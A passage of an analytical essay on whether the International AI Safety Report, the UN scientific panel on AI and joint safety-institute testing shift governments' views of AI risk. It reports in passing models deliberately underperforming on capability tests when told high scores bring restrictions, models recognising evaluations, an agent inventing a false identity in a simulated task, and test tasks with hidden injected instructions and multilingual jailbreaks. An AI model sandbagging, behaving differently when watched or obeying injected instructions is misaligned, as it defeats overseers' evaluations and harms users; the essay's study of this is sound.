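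The evidence about what models can do changed more. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Leading models had also begun to recognise when they were being tested (evaluation awareness), which makes reassuring results harder to trust. These findings come mostly from artificial settings, and experts disagree about how much they reveal about future systems.

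The first edition's 2025 assessment of biological weapons risk relied heavily on OpenAI's tests of its o1 model. Evaluators preferred the model's plans for producing a biological weapon to plans by experts with doctorates 72% of the time, and OpenAI raised its own rating of the risk from low to medium. OpenAI had not tested whether the model helped novices. The report warned that it was becoming harder to rule out large-scale risks from the next models.

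That warning was borne out within a year, when several developers reported that they could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Two studies in the 2026 edition show why. In one, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology lab work. In the other, models without the usual safeguards helped people substantially more than the internet alone did on tasks that stood in for steps towards acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies of this kind had found little or no benefit. The report still called for larger studies, and noted that some experts think obtaining materials and doing the physical work remain serious obstacles.

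The second study came from Anthropic, and OpenAI produced the main result in the first edition. A government that distrusts American AI companies has a reason to discount both, whatever it thinks of the Report's writers. But it isn't clear which way the companies' interests would bias the results, because an alarming result makes a product look powerful but also invites regulation.

The wording on cyberattacks changed because attackers changed their behaviour. AI companies had reported that criminals and state-linked groups were using their models, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the weaknesses in real software. Bengio and colleagues did not conclude that AI had made attacks more frequent, since better detection could also explain the rise. They also did not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the end.

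No edition of the International AI Safety Report gives an overall probability of catastrophe, and the interim edition states that experts had "no consensus" on how likely the worst outcomes were. The 2026 edition includes numerical forecasts, made with the Forecasting Research Institute, and scenarios from the OECD, but both concern AI's capabilities.

The International AI Safety Report gives no overall figure, and there are good reasons for this. Its rules require the writers to present disagreement objectively, and a single number would hide it. But without one, ministers can pick whichever expert opinion they prefer.

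The ban on policy recommendations has a similar effect. The interim edition nearly broke it by arguing that the precautionary principle (the idea that serious dangers justify action before proof is complete) called for more resources to understand and address the risks. The later editions instead describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt useless measures and those that wait may act too late. Cautious and sceptical governments can both find their own position in that description.

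### Why the United States withdrew its backing

Thirty countries nominated someone to the panel for the 2025 edition. All except the United States did so again in 2026. Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. China, Britain and the European Union stayed on the panel.

The United States backed one edition of the report and rejected the next largely because its administration had changed. There is no sign that any particular official came to see the evidence differently. The 2025 edition came out nine days after Donald Trump took office, but the American nominee it named, Saif Khan, had held the same role for the interim edition in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president.

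In July 2025, the panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* still included an American, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Commerce Department. The Trump administration left sometime between then and February 2026, and the department did not respond when asked to comment on the decision.

The administration may have disliked the findings, or it may have objected, as its officials have elsewhere, to any international body that puts risk at the centre of AI policy. The United States was also leaving international arrangements unrelated to AI, including the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. The administration might well have refused to sign a reassuring report too, so its refusal is weak evidence of how dangerous it believes AI to be.

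The changes in the findings don't clearly suggest that the US administration objected to the report's substance either. The text on loss of control had barely changed. The biggest changes concerned biological weapons and cyberattacks, the risks that CAISI, the American testing centre, exists to study. Later in the year, the administration cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, which suggests it didn't consider advanced AI harmless.

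The practical loss was small, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 edition, as did many American academics. China's nominee stayed on the panel and two scientists from Tsinghua University were senior advisers, but no Chinese AI developer appears among the reviewers, though one, Zhipu, had reviewed the 2025 edition. Official backing therefore doesn't reliably show whether a country's AI developers have engaged with the evidence.

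Panel members are expected to promote the findings in their own countries, and the United States no longer has anyone in Washington with that task.

### How governments have used it

The easiest place to look for the Report's influence is in the ministers' introductions to each edition. The ministers usually come from Britain and the country hosting the next summit, and their messages follow the host's priorities. In 2024, South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, mentioned the possibility of autonomous systems exceeding human control. In 2025, the British and French ministers, Peter Kyle and Clara Chappaz, called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and argued that people would not adopt it unless it was safe. The evidence of danger had grown since 2024, but the ministers' tone was more optimistic. They seem to have used the Report to support views they already held.

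A partial exception is Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister who helped introduce the 2026 edition. Alongside India's usual concern with fair access, Vaishnaw wrote that the world's systems for managing AI risk were immature and had few quantitative benchmarks. That is one of the Report's conclusions, and a summit host might not be expected to raise it. But forewords rarely contradict the reports they introduce, and Vaishnaw may already have held this view.

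Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* summarises a session with digital ministers at the Delhi summit. The discussion moved from cautious optimism about scientific assessment to urgent concern about autonomous AI agents, and then to the problem of turning evidence into policy. The speakers included Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, and Alondra Nelson, one of the Report's senior advisers. The session followed the Report's subjects closely, but ministers who attend a session on AI safety are probably among those who least need persuading.

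A reference to the Report in the summit's final declaration would be even weaker evidence of influence, because the team had timed publication to inform the summit and a minister from the host country had already endorsed the project in print. Stronger evidence would be a government accepting a commitment in Delhi that it had refused in Paris, and giving one of the new findings as its reason.

Laws are even harder to credit to the Report. Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to legally require practices that were voluntary, such as publishing a safety framework. The Report describes these laws among other developments, and lawmakers read the same research it draws on.

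Britain's AI Security Institute advises ministers and also houses the Report's secretariat, which the UK government (2025) has agreed to run until the participating countries find it a permanent international home. If British advice resembles the Report, the most likely explanation is that the same institution worked on both. Countries less involved in the project would be a better test of whether the Report changes official risk assessments. Australia's government presents the 2026 edition on its industry department's website and names the Australian who sat on the panel. Panel members are meant to promote the Report in this way, and the page doesn't show that any Australian official revised a risk estimate.

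China Daily, a Chinese state-owned newspaper, covered the launch and stressed that the Report makes no policy recommendations. The article appeared in the paper's English-language global edition, so it is better evidence of what the Chinese government is willing to tell foreigners than of what Chinese officials believe.

In most of these cases, governments seem to have cited the Report to support views they already held. None is a clear case of a government changing its estimate of AI risk because of a finding in the Report.

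### The case for a slow effect

Defenders of the Report can reply that a search for sudden policy changes after each edition would miss the experts' effect. In Haas's account, experts influence governments gradually, by advising officials or becoming officials themselves.

The panel's membership gives this reply some support. Of the 32 people on the panel for the 2026 edition, 25 had also served for the interim edition almost two years earlier. They include an official at the European AI Office, a senior figure at Singapore's media regulator, and civil servants from Kenya and Türkiye. They have read several drafts covering the same evidence and discussed it with one another, and some work on AI policy in their home countries.

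At least one idea has also spread. The evidence dilemma featured in the Report in January 2025. The press release for the UN Panel's preliminary report in July 2026 made almost the same point, that policymakers need evidence but by the time it is clear it may be too late to act. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the passage. But Bengio co-chairs that panel as well, so this shows experts carrying an idea from one expert body to another, and governments would still have to take it up.

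The slow route also depends on people staying in their posts. The American seat passed from one Commerce Department employee to another in 2025 and was empty by February 2026. Many other nominees are academics or executives who may have little contact with ministers. Unless the argument's supporters say how long the effect should take, they can explain away any lack of results. Two years is short by the climate panel's standards, but AI changes a lot in that time.

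A first test of whether the Report influences governments through its panel would be to compare national AI strategies and risk registers from before 2024 with later ones. If it does, governments represented by the same official since 2024 should describe the risks in increasingly similar terms, while those that nominated outsiders or kept changing their nominee should converge less. The panel may not be the cause of such a difference, though, because governments that keep the same official on it may be the ones that cared most from the beginning.

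## The UN scientific panel on AI

Every UN member state could take part in creating the UN Panel, whereas Britain alone set the first rules for the Report. If governments discount evidence because they distrust the process behind it, the UN Panel should be able to win over some that the Report could not. The UN Panel has published one report so far, in July 2026.

### A resolution, an open call and a vote

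The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325. No government, including the Trump administration in the United States, asked for a vote. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 experts serving three-year terms in a personal capacity. Each year they must summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts without prescribing policy. The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days where the panel presents its report to governments.

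More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call in the autumn of 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, picked 40 of them. Under the resolution, he had to consider expertise, geography, gender and governments' nominations, and could pick no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation. The members come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two each. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

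The General Assembly appointed all 40 panel members together in February 2026. The United States, which called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, asked for a recorded vote and lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined it in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China and Russia voted in favour, as did America's allies in Europe and Asia, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The other 72 member states didn't vote.

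The vote tells us little about how risky any government thinks AI is. The panel had not yet written anything, so no government could have been voting on its findings, and a vote in favour did not commit a government to accepting them later. Ukraine supported the panel and abstained only because it objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

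The delegates' speeches that day are more useful, because they show what governments wanted from the panel before they knew its conclusions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* summarises them. Britain's delegate asked the panel's members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. China's delegate wanted them to treat capacity building as a "core issue". Capacity building means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI themselves.

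### Independence from governments

Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026), he compared the panel with two older bodies, the climate panel and the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services, which assesses research on the loss of species and habitats.

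| | Climate panel | Biodiversity platform | UN Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long does an assessment take? | Up to seven years | About three years | One year |
| Do governments help choose the questions? | Yes | Yes | Not formally, though they can give their views at the General Assembly up to twice a year |
| Do governments approve the summary? | Yes, line by line | Yes | No |
| Who decides the rules of procedure? | All member states | All member states | The founding resolution doesn't say |

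Approving a summary commits governments to it, but approval is slow and lets them weaken sentences they dislike. The UN Panel does not seek their approval, so governments are not committed to its report, but the Panel can work faster and write more freely. Its members first met on 3 March 2026 and published their report less than four months later. So far the Panel has not had the problem the Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected, that a UN process would be too slow for the risks of the most advanced systems.

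Developing countries had wanted a larger role for governments. Oweke says their bloc asked for a loose link that would let governments guide the panel's administration, and for more say in nominating experts. Rich countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke was a party to this argument, but the disagreement makes sense. Most leading AI researchers work in a few rich countries and China, so a poor country may have more influence through a vote in a governing body than through its scientists.

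The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a compromise in which an advisory council would review the annual report and could add footnotes, but the resolution includes no such council. Oweke writes that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text.

The members were therefore free to write their own rules, as Britain had asked. According to *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), by July the members had still not publicly explained how they chose topics, weighed evidence or settled disagreements. Virginia Dignum had supported creating the panel as a member of the UN advisory body that recommended it.

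Tucker and colleagues also couldn't tell whether governments filter the panel's conclusions. The UN says its officials neither direct the scientific work nor review the findings. However, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the panel's secretariat, and Oweke writes that governments had not wanted to give that office the job.

Almost everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. Yet four of the 40 members work mainly for large American ones, and Oweke points out that some of these firms have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, but Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations. They also noted that the panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amount each gave.

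Publishing the declarations would be an easy improvement. Removing the four members would be harder to justify, since private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025 and know things about them that outsiders don't. Four people also can't dictate a text to the other 36. But a government that wanted to dismiss the panel could still cite their presence. Officials in Beijing could point to the American companies, and officials in Washington to Jian Wang, a Chinese member who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business.

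### Catastrophic risk in the Preliminary Report

In its Preliminary Report of 1 July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) writes that AI's capabilities are improving faster than methods of managing its risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". One danger is that novices could use AI for malicious purposes in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, and another is that people could lose control of AI. The panel writes that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give more freedom to AI agents, which are systems that plan and act towards goals with little supervision. It adds that current oversight can't adequately manage this risk, because no method reliably detects a model that is hiding its abilities or intentions.

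The panel says firmly that safeguards are weak but is vague about the size of the danger. It gives no probability of catastrophe, and it cites no study when it says the risk of losing control is growing. It also says there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. Bengio went further in a United Nations (2026) press release, saying that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. But a state that puts the risk of such harm at 2% and one that puts it at 10% could both agree with his statement.

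In its chapter on the science of AI (section 3.1), the panel lists self-improving agents and an "exponential acceleration of the technology" as long-term developments, but doesn't say how many years away they are. In the 2023 persuasion experiment, one of the largest disagreements between worried experts and sceptics was over when AI would overtake humans as the main force shaping the future. The chapter does little to help settle that disagreement.

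In the chapter on security (section 3.4), the panel lists loss of control alongside bias, deception and sycophancy (a chatbot's habit of flattering and agreeing with its users), without ranking them. It says that keeping increasingly capable agents under control is an unsolved problem, but the chapter's most detailed evidence concerns cyberattacks. The panel also suggests that rapid international action on shared standards could prevent a race to the bottom, which is close to a policy recommendation.

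Tucker and colleagues criticize the panel for emphasizing catastrophic risk and the most advanced systems and giving less attention to the harms of existing AI. That is a fair description of the launch publicity, but less so of the report. Six of the eight themes in the report's main evidence chapter cover other subjects, including industry concentration, unequal access, disinformation and human rights.

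The resolution limits the panel to civilian AI, which excludes a large source of danger. The panel doesn't assess autonomous weapons or the military use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons. Some governments are racing to develop AI partly because they fear each other's armed forces, and the panel's work won't address that fear.

### The evidence dilemma

The panel's main policy argument, in the governance chapter (section 3.7), is that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", in which they must choose between acting on thin evidence and waiting until it may be too late. Existing policies offer little guidance. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured.

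The panel took the evidence dilemma from the Report, which it cites. A minister who has already considered the Report should therefore not treat the panel's agreement with it as extra confirmation.

The evidence dilemma could still change what governments do, because it is about when to act and doesn't depend on everyone making the same risk estimate. Suppose precautions cost K and would prevent a catastrophe that costs L. A government thinks there is a chance r that the danger is real. If it is real, there is a chance q that proof will arrive too late. If proof arrives in time, the government takes the precautions then. Acting now is cheaper on average when

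K < r × [q × L + (1 − q) × K]

Let q be the chance that proof of the danger arrives too late. If q is zero, waiting has the lower expected cost for any government that isn't certain of the danger. If q is 50%, a state that puts the risk at 10% should act now when the catastrophe would cost more than 19 times as much as the precautions, while a state that puts the risk at 2% should do so only when it would cost more than 99 times as much. The panel could bring both states closer to acting by persuading them that q is high, without changing either state's risk estimate. But they could still disagree about what to do. If both accept that q is 50% and the catastrophe would cost 50 times as much as the precautions, the first state should act and the second should wait.

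### What "broad consensus" means

In a disclaimer at the front, the Preliminary Report describes its text as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. It calls their agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous".

Readers therefore can't assume that any particular member accepts the passages on loss of control, or tell how many, if any, objected to them. The Report's original rules let a government's nominee have a dissent printed, but the Preliminary Report contains no dissents.

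The panel describes its task as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreements. The Report states that expert opinion on loss of control varies greatly, but the Preliminary Report has no similar statement. Tucker and colleagues accuse the panel of smoothing over such differences. The panel does list, in section 4, seven examples of areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, the environment and the use of AI by non-state groups to make chemical or biological weapons. It writes that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological weapons but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. Loss of control isn't on the list, so readers might think experts agree about it more than they do.

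This makes the panel less useful for narrowing disagreement. A sceptical official would want to know why some experts are unconvinced by the warnings and what evidence would change their minds. Still, people from the United States, China, Russia and Iran put their names to a document that calls control of advanced AI an unsolved problem. Even their loose consensus is some evidence that this concern isn't confined to Western researchers.

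### The Geneva meeting

The day before the Global Dialogue opened, Global Issues quoted Ressa in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) as asking, "Now the question is, will its Member States move?" The meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

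Secretary-General Guterres used the findings in his opening speech, published in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. He told delegates that the science contained three warnings, about the speed of AI, the concentration of power over it and the damage it could do to truth. The warning about speed included machines that make choices with less and less human oversight. He then called for common methods of testing the most advanced systems and for a pledge to protect children. But Guterres speaks for the UN and had promoted the panel from the beginning.

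The governments' speeches are a better test. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes two. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. Roberto Viola of the European Commission argued that policy should start from independent science that people can trust, and warned against a race to the bottom. Viola's warning echoes the panel's, but the European Union had already called for an independent panel in February. Strickland's speech also matched the administration's earlier position. As Tanner and colleagues describe them, neither speech included a new view of how likely a catastrophe is.

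Governments' priorities as a group also seem to have changed little. In consultations before the meeting, they were the only type of participant to rank capacity building first, while most others put safety first. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four areas of "emerging convergence" that the meeting's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, listed afterwards: AI's promise for development, weighed against its risks; the gaps between countries in skills and computing power; human rights, especially the protection of children; and the need for international cooperation. Neither catastrophic harm nor loss of control was among them. But delegates had had less than a week to read the panel's report, and such summaries tend to leave out whatever governments dispute.

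Chinese readers found in the report some of what their government had asked for. Fudan University's commentary, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), praised the panel for putting developing countries at the centre and for recognising Chinese open-weight models. It summarised the panel's overall judgement as "AI's benefits are not automatic and its risks are not unmanageable". Bengio had used the same report to warn that science couldn't rule out catastrophe. Ministers who read only one of these descriptions could form very different impressions depending on which they read, even though the two are compatible. The commentary is a university's view, and the Chinese government may see the report differently.

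The best evidence that the panel has had an effect is a private discussion on 23 July, which Tanner and colleagues summarise without naming the speakers. Participants saw views on AI risk converging across international meetings, and partly credited the UN Panel and the Report. The shared concerns included biosecurity, cyberattacks and disruption to jobs. Participants also said that the Report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law.

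This is evidence that officials increasingly use the same list of risks. It doesn't show that they find those risks equally likely, and loss of control was not among the shared concerns listed in the summary. Participants also disagreed about what would make Chinese policymakers take catastrophic risk seriously. Some thought it would take evidence of AI with general human-level abilities, while others thought recent American actions and new models might already be having an effect. Both possibilities fit the view that governments respond to events more than to reports.

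### What five months can show

By December 2026, the Preliminary Report had been public for five months, long enough to see whether governments immediately changed course because of it. No government appears to have announced that the panel's findings changed its view of the risk. Governments did attend the meeting, and some officials now use the panel's work to describe the problem.

Five months is too short to rule out a slower effect, because governments revise budgets and national strategies over a year or more. Suppose the chance of five months without an announcement is 95% if the panel has no influence and 85% if its influence is slow. The likelihood ratio in favour of no influence is then only about 1.1, which should barely change anyone's opinion of the panel.

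The panel also calls this report preliminary and plans a comprehensive one for 2027. Before then, it intends to publish shorter briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and whether governance instruments work. It has not listed loss of control as a subject, but the list is still open.

The next Global Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Under the resolution, that meeting's co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, are to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" of their priorities. If governments that put capacity building first in 2026 now asked for action on loss of control and cited a particular panel finding, that would suggest the panel had influenced them. The General Assembly may also decide in 2027 whether to continue the panel's mandate. If it votes, that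 will be governments' first vote on the panel after seeing its conclusions, and the result can be compared with the 117 to 2 vote of February 2026.

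## Joint testing by the safety institutes

The Report and the UN Panel summarise other people's research, whereas the Network's members test AI models themselves. Their joint exercises check whether institutes in different countries get the same results when they test the same model and, if not, why. If governments respond mainly to demonstrations of danger, tests should influence them more than reports do, but the joint exercises were never meant to estimate how dangerous any model is.

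The Network has published three of these exercises.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Four tested, names withheld |
| Subjects | School maths, reading comprehension, ability in different languages | Refusing harmful requests, hacking | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking |
| Languages | 14, in one of the three tests | 10 | 9, for fraud and leaks |
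| Participants | Britain, Singapore and the United States, with advice from other members | Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The United States helped analyse the hacking tests | The same nine, without the United States |

### The pilot

Three institutes ran the pilot shortly before the Network's first meeting, in San Francisco. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on several public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for scoring models. The institutes knew that leading models already scored close to the maximum on two of these, but they accepted this because they wanted to compare their own procedures.

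On the maths benchmark, Singapore's institute first scored 89.9%, while the American institute scored 96.4% and the British 94.8%. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The institutes then shared their code and read through the model's answers together (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text it let the model write. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

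The reading benchmark included questions with no answer, to see whether the model would make one up. The American institute scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. This time the difference came from a choice about elicitation, the effort testers make to get the most out of a model. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two had used basic instructions. Either approach can be right, since a tester who wants to know the most a model could do should work hard on the instructions, but one who wants to know how it performs for an ordinary user perhaps shouldn't.

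The institutes discussed registering their plans before future tests and agreeing on how to report negative results. The American institute tested the model in 14 languages and found that it did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The second exercise looked more closely at language.

### Ten languages

AI developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but do much of that work in English. To see whether the safeguards held up in other languages, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Singapore ran the tests, and people at each institute graded the responses in languages they knew.

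*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results without revealing which model got which score. On average, one model gave acceptable responses 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, where at least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Privacy safeguards, however, were weaker in English than in other languages.

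Britain led a separate set of hacking tests on Mistral Large, using one public benchmark and one that France had developed. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. The testers made more than 130,000 attempts, but the joint statement that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes issued in Paris in February 2025 gives no scores for them. It also warns against taking either set of tests as a sign that a model is unsafe or fit for release.

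### Agents

By July 2025 the institutes had moved on to testing AI agents. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) announced the results to coincide with a Network meeting in Vancouver, and the full report followed in January 2026.

Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks. Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools so they couldn't move real money or expose real data. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third group was innocent but vague or risky, such as posting some tweets, one of which contained a password.

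In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), Seah, Zheng and colleagues report that the larger agent passed about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. These rates are much lower than those in the language exercise, and Seah and colleagues think agents may be harder to make safe than chatbots. But the pass rate measures competence as well as safety, because an agent could fail without doing anything dangerous. It failed if it refused an innocent task or could not use the tools that some of those tasks involved. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks.

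Another problem was that in at least seven English cases, an agent seemed to realise that its surroundings were simulated. One invented a false identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while advising the user to run such simulations responsibly. It might or might not have refused if it had believed the application was genuine.

Britain led the hacking tests, which it ran with Australia and the EU's AI Office on two other models. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes how testers changed one setting at a time to see which affected the scores. Doubling the text limit for each attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), produced almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's score but barely affected the other's. The agents ran into software bugs on 13% to 40%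 of the tasks they failed, so the tests may have underestimated what the agents could do.

The joint testing helps in deciding how far to trust a test, though it doesn't give a minister a risk estimate. An institute that had set a model's temperature badly could have reported that the model was worse at hacking than it was.

### How two honest institutes can disagree

The exercises produced thousands of responses, and grading them by hand is slow, so institutes often use another AI model as a grader. In the language exercise, the AI grader disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin.

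In an example from Vij and colleagues, a model was asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned possible legal and ethical problems but also explained what the test would require. The automated grader accepted the response because it was factual and included a warning, but the human grader rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to encourage the test. Responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful help were the most common cause of disagreement.

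Suppose two institutes grade the same 1,000 Japanese responses, one with human graders and the other with the automated grader. They would disagree about 189 responses. If the humans accepted 700 and the automated grader was more lenient in every disputed case, it would accept 889, so one institute would report that the model behaved acceptably 70% of the time and the other 89%. If the automated grader was more lenient in half the disputed cases and stricter in the rest, both institutes would report about 70%, and neither would notice that they disagreed about which responses were harmful.

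Agents were harder to grade. The two automated graders in the third exercise disagreed with human graders on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average. Some agents started on a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. Human graders failed these agents for partly complying, but the automated graders sometimes passed them. The automated graders were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin, so subtracting the same amount from every score wouldn't fix the problem.

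Some disagreement would remain even if every institute used human graders. Canada's institute graded responses in Cantonese, and one prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. That copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was no longer an offence there, but it would still have been one in Britain, where copyright lasts for 70 years after an author's death. A Canadian and a British grader could each apply their own country's law correctly and give the same response different marks.

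The clearest example of two institutes getting different results is a smaller exercise that Singapore and South Korea ran in 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three agents would expose sensitive data during routine office work. The two institutes used the same agents, 12 scenarios, automated grader and marking criteria, but each built its own software to run the tests, partly to find out whether that would change the results.

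On the six scenarios that Singapore wrote, one agent completed the work correctly and safely in 58.3% of Singapore's runs but only 35.0% of South Korea's. Each figure comes from 60 runs, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The agent handled data safely in almost every run at both institutes, and the difference came from how often it got the whole task right. By that measure, it was the best of the three agents in Singapore and the worst in South Korea.

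An official who saw only one set of results could easily choose the wrong agent. Baek and colleagues had consulted each other throughout and had no commercial or political reason to favour either result. If two friendly institutes can differ this much, a government that receives an unwelcome result from a rival can reasonably question the method.

### Who belongs, and what the United States does

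China and India aren't members of the Network. The institutes have tested models in Mandarin and Cantonese without any Chinese institute taking part. For example, Australia ran its own Mandarin tests in the second exercise.

NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI with founding the Network, and CAISI's predecessor helped lead the pilot. After that, the United States took a smaller part in the testing. It contributed analysis to the hacking tests of February 2025, but it isn't listed as a participant in the language tests or in any part of the July 2025 exercise. Neither list comes with an explanation. The change of administration in January 2025 may have been the reason, although a staff shortage would have had the same effect.

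The United States stayed in the Network, however, and in December 2025 CAISI hosted the members in San Diego. They confirmed the Network's new name and mandate there, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The new name drops "safety" but describes the three exercises better than the old one did, because they had been about measurement from the beginning.

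The members have also been slow to link test results to real-world harm. In February 2026 they published a list of points they agreed on, such as stating a test's purpose in advance and giving enough detail for others to repeat it. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists questions they hadn't settled. One was whether testers should use a risk model, meaning a theory of how the ability they are measuring could lead to harm. Without one, testers can infer little from a high score on a hacking benchmark about how likely a serious cyberattack is.

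CAISI now has more influence over the Network's methods than over its tests. Britain is coordinating the Network in 2026, and the members released their first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), at a meeting in Seoul in July. The AI Security Institute says the guide builds on existing publications, most notably one from NIST. According to NIST, CAISI takes part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Officials in Beijing could reasonably conclude that at least one member sees the Network's methods as a way to compete with China.

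It is unclear how much CAISI can contribute in future. ABC News reported in November 2026 that its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 the government hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

American policy towards the British institute has also been erratic. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story published by the Straits Times in October, cites a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI before release, and had now reversed that decision. Neither the two companies nor Trump's representatives commented. If the report is right, the United States, which founded the Network, spent part of 2026 trying to keep its newest models from the institute that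 was coordinating it. Britain and the United States have nonetheless tested models together outside the Network, including the Chinese model Kimi K3.

### Whether common methods lead to common beliefs

Supporters of joint testing can argue that governments won't agree about the dangers of AI until they agree on how to measure what it can do. The pilot provides some support for this. Singapore and the United States initially got scores 6.5 percentage points apart, and comparing their code narrowed the gap to 0.2 points. If they had published separately, their governments might have argued over a difference caused by a software error. Little was at stake because the test covered school maths, but the same error in a test of biological weapons knowledge could matter a great deal.

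Two governments could reach the same view of AI risk without common methods, for example because they suffered the same cyberattack or because both trusted one country's institute. Common methods also don't guarantee agreement. The two sides in the 2023 persuasion experiment largely agreed about AI's future capabilities but still disagreed widely about the risk when it ended.

The Network's members are the United States and countries friendly to it, and they might well have believed one another's results anyway. The three exercises don't show that a shared method can persuade a government that distrusts the institute using it. But the members don't all agree about AI risk. The United States stopped backing the Report while Britain and the European Union did not, yet all three remain in the Network.

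Members may find it easier to stay in the Network because it doesn't ask them to say how dangerous AI is. An administration that dislikes talk of catastrophe can still help write a guide to scoring benchmarks. If the Network began publishing joint risk estimates, the United States might leave it too.

Outsiders can use the Network's methods. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B and repeat the pilot, and Singapore's institute has published the prompts from the language exercise, so a Chinese laboratory, for example, could run them. But the results of the agent exercise are harder to check because the institutes withheld the models' names.

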